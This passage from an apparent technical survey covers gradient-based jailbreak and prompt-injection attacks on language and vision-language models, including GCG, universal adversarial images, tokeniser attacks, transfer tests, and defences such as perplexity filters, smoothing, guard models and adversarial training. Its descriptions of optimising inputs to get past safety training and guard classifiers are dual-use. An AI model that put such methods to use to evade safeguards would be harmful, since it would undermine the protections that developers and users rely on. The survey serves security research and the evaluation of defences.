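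$$\tilde s_i(v)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v\cdot\nabla_{e_{v_j}}\log p\big(o\mid x_{1:i-1},v_j,x_{i+1:m}\big).$$

Here $e_v$ is the candidate's embedding, $v_j$ is one of the random tokens, $x$ is the prompt of $m$ tokens, and $o$ is the output the attacker wants. The random tokens are spread across the embedding space, so Jones and colleagues conjecture that the average approximates the loss better over long distances than any single gradient does.

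The averaging clearly helped. In one test, Jones and colleagues measured how often each search could make GPT-2 produce a given three-token output, counting only outputs that at least one search had produced. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. In these tests the attacker controlled every token before the output, with no closing marker in between.

### A robust model or a weak attack?

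A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is too weak to find its flaws. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to tell the two apart for image classifiers. They keep all of a defended network except its last layer, which they retrain to separate slightly altered copies of a picture from copies altered by the full perturbation budget. The new network must have adversarial examples, because every copy in the second group is one. If the attack used to test the original defence can't find any, its failure against that defence is little evidence of robustness. The original tests of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

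Carlini and colleagues built a similar test for text, using brute force to find prompts with a known effect. They took openings from Wikipedia, put huge numbers of short token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may write a closing bracket if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". They made the rarest continuation the target, and an attack succeeded if it found any sequence that produced it. Some tests allowed two tokens and others up to twenty.

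ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Brute force solves every test by construction, but a simple calculation gives a fairer comparison. Carlini and colleagues set the rarity of the targets at one in a million. If one sequence in a million works, a fresh random search of a million sequences succeeds with probability

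$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63 .$$

Blind guessing would therefore beat both attacks for anyone who could afford a million runs of the model.

The low scores are consistent with ARCA's 84% success on GPT-2 in the chat test, where it had thirty tokens and the targets were not deliberately rare. But they make ARCA's failures on Vicuna poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues ran the planted tests only on GPT-2, because brute force on larger models takes too much compute. They argued that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

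### Why the images worked

Carlini and colleagues tested the image attacks on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA-Adapter, all open models that add image input to a language model from the LLaMA family. They started from an image of random noise and ran projected gradient descent on its pixels for up to 500 steps. The loss was again the model's error on the chosen opening of the reply, and they backpropagated it through the language model, the projector and the image encoder. The attack succeeded on every model, whatever the user's question.

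One reason is that pixel values, unlike tokens, can change in small steps along the gradient. Another is that an image has many more values to change, with 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, while the text attacker could choose only thirty tokens.

The other reason is that the language model receives the image as soft tokens, which needn't match any word. In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, no text could supply the vector (0.1, 1.9), but an image might. Safety training on text covers only sequences of real tokens, so the model's behaviour on vectors between those tokens is largely untested. MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added the image encoder, so MiniGPT-4 can't have failed because later training undid the safety training. That remains a possible explanation for LLaVA, whose developers trained Vicuna further.

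Carlini and colleagues measured how far each successful image had moved from the starting noise, using the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values). The distance averaged 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the other models' averages are only about 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's. If the values run from 0 to 1 in a 224 by 224 pixel image, a distance of 0.86 corresponds to a typical change of about half a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

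Another reason for the perfect success rate is that the attacker had the gradients of the whole model and could change the image without limit, with no photograph to preserve. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attempted a harder task in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They altered real photographs within a fixed budget, using only the gradients of the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. With changes of up to about 13 levels out of 255, the models' descriptions no longer matched the original picture in at least 93% of cases. Making the models describe another picture, chosen at random, worked only 2% to 41% of the time. A budget four times as large raised the highest rate only to 46%. One successful attack made a model describe a tank as an ambulance.

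### A conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search could also make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. Their evidence was that some input vectors produce such output, as the image attacks had shown, and that existing text searches miss solutions known to exist.

Neither point proves the conjecture. Real tokens occupy only isolated points in the embedding space, so a model could misbehave on inputs between them and still behave well on every possible text. The planted solutions did consist of real tokens, but they made GPT-2 write rare, harmless ones, such as a bracket, which doesn't show that any text overrides Vicuna's safety training. The study did show that the failure of the 2023 text attacks was no assurance that the models were safe. Later that year, Zou, Wang and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with a stronger search in *Universal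 and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

### One image for many questions

A universal image is the counterpart of a universal trigger. The attacker optimises it over many questions at once, so that it has the same effect whatever the user asks.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, made such images for four open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Without an image, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.9–18.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test. With the most effective kind of image, the rates rose to 65–93%. Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds each colour value to a whole number, which could make the attack fail, so the researchers had to make the optimisation tolerate small errors.

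In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether universal images also work on models they were not optimised on, using more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model used to make it, including on new questions. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as one made for a single model. But the images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model.

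Transfer improved only between near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues tried an image on models that shared the original's starting weights and training data but had also been trained on some extra data. Another language model scored the replies for harmful help, and the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training on the same data also gradually weakened the effect. However, an attacker who optimized images on eight close relatives of the target could make them transfer almost perfectly. This fits the soft-token explanation, in which each model learns its own way of using the space between word embeddings, so an image tuned to one model has no particular meaning for another.

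Rahmatullaev and colleagues reported that their images transferred between models, but their results are closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' than this claim suggests. They optimised an image on three of their four models and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each model and with two versions of the attack. Only LLaVA's rate rose clearly, from 18.5% to about 32%. The other three stayed at 5% or below, within about two percentage points of their rates without an image. LLaVA also had the highest rate without an image. Because the baseline used no image, part of LLaVA's rise might come from the presence of any image rather than from the attack.

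The limit on transfer may not be permanent. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports universal images that, even when made on a single model, transfer better than earlier ones. The definition of success also matters. *VisInject* (2026) scores whether a universal image disrupts an answer separately from whether it inserts the attacker's chosen content. Zini and colleagues' results indicate that disruption can be common where insertion is rare.

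### Models that turn images into tokens

Some newer models represent images with discrete tokens instead of soft tokens. An image tokeniser converts a picture into tokens from a fixed list, much as a text tokeniser does with a sentence. An encoder first computes a vector $h$ for each part of the image. The tokeniser then replaces $h$ with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of vectors learned in training. This replacement is called quantisation, and gradients can't pass through it.

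Suppose the codebook has two entries, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the encoder outputs $h$ = (0.4, 0.1). The nearest entry is (0, 0). If a change to the pixels moves $h$ to (0.45, 0.1), the nearest entry is still (0, 0), so the language model receives the same input and the slope of the loss is zero. Once the first coordinate of $h$ passes 0.5, the selected entry jumps to (1, 0).

Attackers can get round this with a straight-through estimator, which developers already use to train such tokenisers. The model runs normally, with quantisation. When the gradient passes back, the estimator treats quantisation as if it had left $h$ unchanged:

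$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\;:=\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial c(h)},$$

where $c(h)$ is the chosen codebook entry. If the gradient at (0, 0) is (−2, 0), the attacker assigns the same gradient to $h$ and pushes its first coordinate upwards to lower the loss. Several small steps take it past 0.5, and the token changes. The restored gradient is only a guide, since the loss at (1, 0) may differ from what the slope at (0, 0) predicts. The first-order estimate for swapping text tokens has the same weakness. Images have the advantage that the encoder's output can move gradually towards the boundary.

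Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, used a different bypass on Chameleon, a family of Meta models that turns each image into 1,024 tokens. They trained a small network to approximate quantisation smoothly and optimised images through it. These images got past the model's safeguards on about 71% of test requests, compared with 64% for the text search introduced by Zou and colleagues, which needed about 2.6 times as much computation. But the image figures come from runs that used the smooth network in place of quantisation. With the real tokeniser restored, the success rate fell from 71% to 47.5% for one version of the attack and from 70% to zero for the other. Much of the advantage over text therefore came from vectors that do not correspond to any real image token.

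Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, made the first systematic study of attacks on the tokeniser itself. Their cheapest attack needs neither the language model nor the codebook. It changes the pixels so that the encoder's vectors move as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

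where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change and $\epsilon$ the budget. An attacker can also steer the vectors towards those of another picture. In one example, a model captioned a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog resting among autumn leaves.

Changing the tokens is not enough for an attack to succeed, since even failed attacks on one family of models changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Many codebook entries must be nearly interchangeable, so success depends on how far the vectors move.

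Quantisation alone gave little protection once the attacker had restored the gradient. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a multimodal language model that uses the UniTok tokeniser on three sets of questions about pictures. Attacks through the whole model, with changes of at most 2/255, cut its average accuracy from 66.9% to 10.0%. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used quantisation as a defence, adding it to a model built like LLaVA. Their model resisted 98.4% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5, and they credit part of the gain to the interrupted gradient. An attacker who restores the gradient may do better, so a demanding test of that part of the defence requires such an attack.

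### Training the tokeniser to resist

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used their attack to train more robust tokenisers. For each training image, they searched for the change that moved the encoder's vectors furthest, then adjusted the encoder so that the altered image gave nearly the same vectors as the original tokeniser gave for the clean one. The codebook and language model don't change, so a developer can put the new encoder straight into an existing system. The training needs no labels. The table gives average accuracy on the three question sets for encoders trained with different budgets.

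| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Trained at 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Trained at 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

Training with the smallest budget gives most of the protection and lowers accuracy on clean images by about four percentage points. Larger budgets reduce accuracy further and add little protection, and the largest is worse than 12/255 on all three measures. The test was harder than the training because its attacks used the gradients of the whole model, while the training attack used only the encoder's.

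Training a whole system against attacks on one task gives better results on that task but can make the tokeniser much worse for others. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared this approach with training only the tokeniser's encoder, using another tokeniser, TiTok. An image classifier was 79.4% accurate under attack when they trained it together with the tokeniser, and 64.4% when they trained only the encoder. But when they used the jointly trained tokeniser in a retrieval model, accuracy on clean inputs in one test fell from 71.8% to 15.2%. It fell only to 60.4% when they used the tokeniser with the separately trained encoder.

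## Mid-2023 to 2026: greedy coordinate gradient, its transfer and its defences

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the stronger text search that Carlini and colleagues had thought possible. It became the usual starting point for gradient attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from it.

### One step of the search

GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a short run of tokens after it, called a suffix. The attacker chooses how the reply should begin. Suppose a developer has told a cookery assistant to discuss nothing but food, and a tester wants it to begin a reply with "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

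$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y_h\mid x,\,y_{1:h-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $y_1$ to $y_H$ are the tokens of the target opening. If the opening had only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be 0.072 and the loss would be 2.63. A swap in the suffix that raised the first probability to 0.4 would cut the loss to 1.24. The loss leaves out the rest of the reply because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on.

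Each step starts with one forward and one backward pass, which give the first-order estimate for every token at every suffix position. GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates at each position. It then makes $B$ copies of the suffix and changes one token in each, choosing both the position and the new token from that position's shortlist at random. It runs the model on all the copies to measure their true losses and keeps the copy with the lowest loss. GCG doesn't compare that copy with the previous suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

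By default, the suffix has 20 tokens, $k$ is 256, $B$ is 512 and the search takes 500 steps. The shortlists therefore hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. Llama 2, one of the models that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 640,000 single swaps, and each step tests roughly one in 1,250 of these. The whole search takes 256,000 trial runs of the model and 500 gradient computations. Trying every swap at every step would take about 320 million runs.

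### What GCG added to HotFlip and AutoPrompt

GCG checks the true loss of its candidate swaps, as AutoPrompt does and the original HotFlip does not. But AutoPrompt picks one position before comparing candidates, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions together, so it can avoid a poor swap at one position when a good one is available elsewhere.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a method that optimises free vectors and rounds them to real tokens. Each method had 20 tokens to optimise and 500 steps. In one test, the attacker had to make the model write an exact harmful phrase. In another, a single suffix had to work on 100 requests not used in the search. The table gives the success rates.

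| Method | Exact phrase, Vicuna | Exact phrase, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was good enough to get harmful replies, and GCG did better only when the attacker needed exact words. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, GCG did much better than AutoPrompt on both tests.

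The comparison may slightly favour GCG. Both methods had a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 512 trial runs per step, but AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, so it had only 256 different swaps to try. At least half its runs may therefore have been repeats.

Another result suggests that GCG often got stuck. When Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request to Llama 2, they succeeded on 56% of the requests. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests together worked on 88% of them, although finding one suffix for many requests is harder.

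### The transfer results of 2023

To make one suffix work for many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients across requests and choose the token swap with the lowest total loss. They begin with one request and add another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. They can also sum across several models if the models share a tokeniser, because each gradient entry must refer to the same token in every model.

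They made suffixes this way on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one case also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models of the time, using 388 new harmful requests. These success rates come from the paper's results table; its text gives slightly higher ones for the GPT models.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
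| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The widely quoted figures are in the bottom row, where the attacker gets four attempts at each request. PaLM 2's replies varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues also looked at eight replies and counted a success if any complied. They suggest the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies.

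Longer optimisation sometimes reduced transfer. In the run on four models, success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models was still decreasing slowly. The suffix had apparently begun to overfit to those four models.

### Re-tests from 2024 to 2026

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to measure how much a suffix increased the share of requests that each model answered harmfully. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some other models but caused no increase in harmful replies from Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling.

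The developers of those three models had all used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Such models were hard to attack even directly. Suffixes optimised on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between its two sizes. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much easier to attack, although some of them looked just as safe in ordinary tests.

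Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They made only three suffixes for each set of source models, and results varied greatly between runs. The study therefore shows that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describes the triggers more cautiously as "not consistently transferable".

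Later work supports the narrower claim. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer depends on the model, the request and the suffix, and that some suffixes work on many requests they were not made for. In *Beyond Suffixes*, by Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), transfer depended far more on the target model than on the source model. Attack text made on four other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2. Much of the early evidence for transfer therefore came from targets that were easy to attack.

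Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested commercial models from 2025 as agents, which use tools such as email and calendars. The attacker hid an instruction in material that the agent would read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the instruction, which software checked by inspecting the accounts afterwards. This avoids having to judge whether a reply is harmful.

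They optimised the attack text on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and selected cases where it had worked on that model at least some of the time. The table gives success rates for text made for one task and for text made to work on many.

| Target | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
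| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Attacks transferred substantially between Qwen models, as they did between the related image-and-text models discussed in earlier sections, but barely transferred to models outside the Qwen family. An attacker without access to a model closely related to the target now gains little from GCG alone.

### How lenient judges inflate success rates

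Many studies have counted an attack as a success if the reply contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". But a reply can pass this check and still be off-topic, garbled or harmless. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks with this check and with GPT-4o, which judged whether the content was harmful. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

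The phrase check did not work at all on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that rarely uses such phrases in its reasoning. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 4.0% of harmful requests to this model and 12.3% of a separate set of harmful coding requests. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but their three models also differ in developer, age and training. Their search used 100 trial runs per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the number in the original GCG work, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

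Model judges make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels drawn from a collection of 6,642. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The test was deliberately hard because it included only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Judges would do better on an ordinary mixture, but a success rate counts the replies marked as harmful, so errors among those replies are the ones that distort it.

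The study corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of replies marked as harmful that people also consider harmful. If the reported rate is 60% and the judge's precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 30%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate fell to last place after correction. That attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to wrongly mark a reply as harmful. The correction does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed, so it can understate an attack's success rate.

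Published results for GCG vary widely, partly because studies use different judges and settings. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected success rates for Llama 2 7B from five papers: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Some of these figures come from different experiments. The 88% is the rate for one suffix on the 25 requests used to make it, whereas Zou and colleagues got 56% with a separate suffix for each request.

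### Removing the slow parts of GCG

Most of GCG's computing time goes on trial runs. Gradient descent on relaxed prompts, the approach behind GBDA, avoids most of these runs. *Claudini* lists two newer examples, PGD and ADC.

The hard step is converting the mixtures of tokens back to real ones. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that this step loses much of the precision gained in the search. In their tests, GBDA succeeded on 8% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 69% for GCG. On Mistral-7B, GBDA succeeded on 54%, but the model complied with 52% of the requests without any attack. *Claudini* tested 33 published methods on an open safety classifier from OpenAI, and the most successful, with a 47.5% success rate, was a descendant of GCG that swaps real tokens.

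Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors known as hidden states. The method records hidden states and true gradients from example attacks, then fits a linear formula that predicts one from the other:

$$\hat g = A h + b .$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state from a middle layer, $\hat g$ is the predicted gradient, and $A$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. During an attack, a partial forward pass supplies $h$, and the search uses $\hat g$ to shortlist token swaps. It still checks every candidate's true loss, so a poor prediction wastes trial runs but can't make a bad swap look good.

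With predicted gradients, GCG succeeded about as often as before and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The last column shows the rates for random suffixes with no search.

| Model | True gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
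| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |

On the newer Qwen3-4B, the rates were only 5.0% and 4.4%. These searches took only roughly 5 to 10 seconds per attack. With the original settings, each backward pass comes with 512 trial runs, so removing the backward pass would save much less. The formula also has to be refitted for each new model or type of request.

If an approximate gradient works as well as a true one, the gradient may not be contributing much. Hofer and colleagues tested this by replacing GCG's shortlists with random tokens and keeping the rest of the search the same. On two groups of agent tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the normal version about 25%, so most of the success there must have come from the trial runs. The result comes from one small model, and it contrasts with the older experiments on classifiers, in which gradients clearly helped. Still,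 researchers need to compare GCG with random proposals before they can attribute its success to the gradient.

### Producing readable text

GCG's suffixes usually look like random scraps of words and code, which makes them easy to detect. Turbal and colleagues therefore take the shortlists of candidate tokens from a diffusion language model, which fills blanks in a text in any order, using the words on both sides. At each step, the search uses this model to propose tokens that fit a given position, provisionally fills any remaining blanks and measures how likely the target model is to begin its reply as the attacker wants. The search then keeps the best candidate, as GCG does. It needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

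On 48 harmful requests, this attack succeeded 85% of the time against Llama 3 8B, while GCG never succeeded. That gap overstates the attack's advantage. To save memory, Turbal and colleagues rounded the models' weights to four bits, and GCG succeeded 25% of the time on the unrounded 8B model. They also stopped every search after an hour, and their method used other language models to pick the most promising of several finished attacks. Still, the method succeeded 71% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, where no other attack in the comparison exceeded 29%.

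AI agents have also devised search algorithms stronger than the published ones they started from, as *Claudini* reports.

### Where the tokens go

Most tests of GCG put the attack text at the end of the prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues also optimised text for the beginning, and found that the better position depended on the model. The success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 60% with the text at the beginning and 45% with it at the end, while on Mistral-7B the rates were 71% and 94%.

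They then tried each piece of text in both places and counted a success if either worked. For text optimised at the beginning, this raised success on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. The effect on transfer was larger. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original place and on 73% when tried in both. Some of the gain comes from having two attempts, but a real attacker can also make two, so a test that fixes the position understates the risk.

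Hofer and colleagues found that, on one group of tasks, splitting 30 tokens between the two sides of the planted instruction gave about 14% success. Extra attempts can't explain the difference between this and the other placements of the same number of tokens, which gave 8% when all 30 came before the instruction and 3% when all came after it.

### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

A simple defence is to reject prompts that don't look like normal language. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

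$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i\mid t_{1:i-1})\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $t_i$ is the $i$th token. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If it gives each a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. GCG chooses tokens without regard to their neighbours, so its suffixes tend to score very high.

Turbal and colleagues set a filter's threshold at the 90th percentile of ordinary chat prompts. With the filter, GCG's success rate fell from 69% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77% to zero on Mistral-7B. It also fell to zero on the two Llama 3 models, where GCG had rarely worked even without the filter. The readable attack succeeded as often as before, on 71% to 100% of requests depending on the model.

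A threshold at the 90th percentile also rejects about one ordinary prompt in ten, which few services could accept. A higher threshold would reject fewer ordinary prompts but let attackers use prompts with higher perplexity. Perplexity filters are useful against unmodified GCG, but they are weak evidence of safety against attackers who optimise for fluency.

### Random smoothing and its cost

GCG's suffixes are fragile. Meade and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Robey and colleagues that small changes to characters disrupt many attacks. A smoothing defence exploits this by making several copies of the prompt, changing random characters in each, running the model on all of them and following the majority.

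Suppose that an attack survives the random changes in 20% of copies, and that the copies succeed or fail independently. With five copies, the chance that it survives in at least three is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.2)^j(0.8)^{5-j}\approx 0.058 ,$$

so the vote cuts its success from 20% to about 6%. The defender pays for five runs of the model instead of one, and the random changes also put typing errors into honest users' questions. Heavier noise breaks more attacks and spoils more answers.

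By the same arithmetic, the vote can help the attacker: if an attack survives in 80% of copies, the vote raises its success rate to about 94%. A readable attack that relies on the meaning of its words may well survive a few typing errors, as ordinary questions do. Turbal and colleagues tested their attack against filters but not against smoothing, so it is unknown how often it would survive. An attacker who knows about the noise can also search for text that withstands it, though averaging over many noisy copies makes each step of the search take more computation.

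### Adversarial training on tokens or embeddings

Filters and smoothing leave the model itself unchanged. Adversarial training changes the weights so that the model gives a safe reply even under attack. In its embedding version, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(e+\delta,\,y_{\text{safe}})\right],$$

where $e$ stands for the prompt's embeddings, $\delta$ for the attacker's shift, $\epsilon$ for its largest permitted size, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y_{\text{safe}}$ for the reply the model should give. The inner part finds the shift that makes the safe reply least likely, and the outer part trains the model to give that reply anyway. The token version replaces the shift with a search over real tokens.

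Embedding attacks are popular for adversarial training because they take little compute. At its default settings, GCG would need 256,000 trial runs for every training example. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a one-step embedding attack took about a fifth of a second, while even a shortened version of GCG took around ten seconds. Embedding attacks can also be more powerful than token attacks. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps of projected gradient descent succeeded on 72% of harmful requests. GCG had succeeded on 49% of requests from the same collection.

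Tests on HotFlip's news classifier showed that resistance to small shifts doesn't guarantee resistance to token swaps. Chat models and modern training methods may behave differently, but only a test with real tokens can show whether they do.

A model can also resist familiar attacks and fail against stronger ones. *Claudini* includes tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model adversarially trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. In each of 50 tests, an attacker with the model's weights tried to make it write the single word "Hacked". The best published search, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time, and a newer search succeeded every time. These results show that the training had not removed the weakness, but they don't measure how well an attacker without the weights would do.

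### Testing by attackers who know the defence

As with image classifiers, a defence that stops a standard attack may only have made that attack's search harder. An adaptive test therefore uses an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

Sometimes a better starting suffix raises GCG's success rate without any change to the algorithm. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests models that developers have fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. It uses versions of the model saved during fine-tuning to find a good starting suffix, then runs ordinary GCG on the finished model. This raised the success rate to 88%. Outsiders don't normally have the saved versions, but developers do, and they can run the test before release.

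Turbal and colleagues did something similar with a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks prompts it labels unsafe. Llama Guard 3 stopped GCG completely on all four of their models. But when they added the guard's output to the loss for their own search, the attack passed the guard and succeeded on 65% to 98% of requests. *Claudini* argues that developers should, at a minimum, test a defence with automated attacks tailored to it.

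An adaptive test doesn't have to use gradients. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, a black-box attack in which a language model writes readable instructions and revises them based on the target's responses. On Qwen3-4B, TAP attacks made for many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, although only GCG used the model's weights. The search took 2.4 hours for TAP and 21.9 hours for GCG.

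On GPT-5, GCG text transferred from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. TAP's overall success rate was only 4.7%, but over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and planted instruction. A test that relied on transferred GCG text would have missed nearly all of these combinations.

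## 2023–2026: weaknesses in the tokeniser

GCG and similar searches choose tokens directly, but most attackers can send only text, which a tokeniser then splits by fixed rules. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately from the model, using less text, and often reuse one made for an older model. The model can therefore receive tokens, or sequences of tokens, that rarely or never appeared in its training data. Some of the resulting weaknesses help attackers, while others mostly hinder gradient methods.

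### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to tokenise text. To build the vocabulary, BPE splits a sample of text into single characters or bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokeniser then applies these merges to new text in the same order.

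Suppose the sample contains "tin" six times, "pin" four times and "tins" three times. The letters "i" and "n" occur together 13 times, more than any other pair, so the first merge creates "in". The second merge creates "tin", because "t" and "in" occur together nine times. The third creates "pin". The token "in" stays in the vocabulary, although the tokeniser no longer produces it for any word in the sample.

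*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but chooses the merge that most raises the likelihood of the sample. Unigram starts with a large set of possible pieces and repeatedly discards the least useful ones. Most tokenisers also split the text at spaces first, so "New York" can't become a single token.

### One wrong letter, several wrong tokens

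With the small vocabulary above, "tin" is one token. If someone types "tiin", only the first merge applies, and the tokeniser produces "t", "i" and "in". The extra letter replaces a familiar token with three fragments that carry none of its meaning.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect in five families of tokeniser. They replaced random characters in some texts, dropped random words from others, and counted the tokens that changed. At the same rate of noise, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words.

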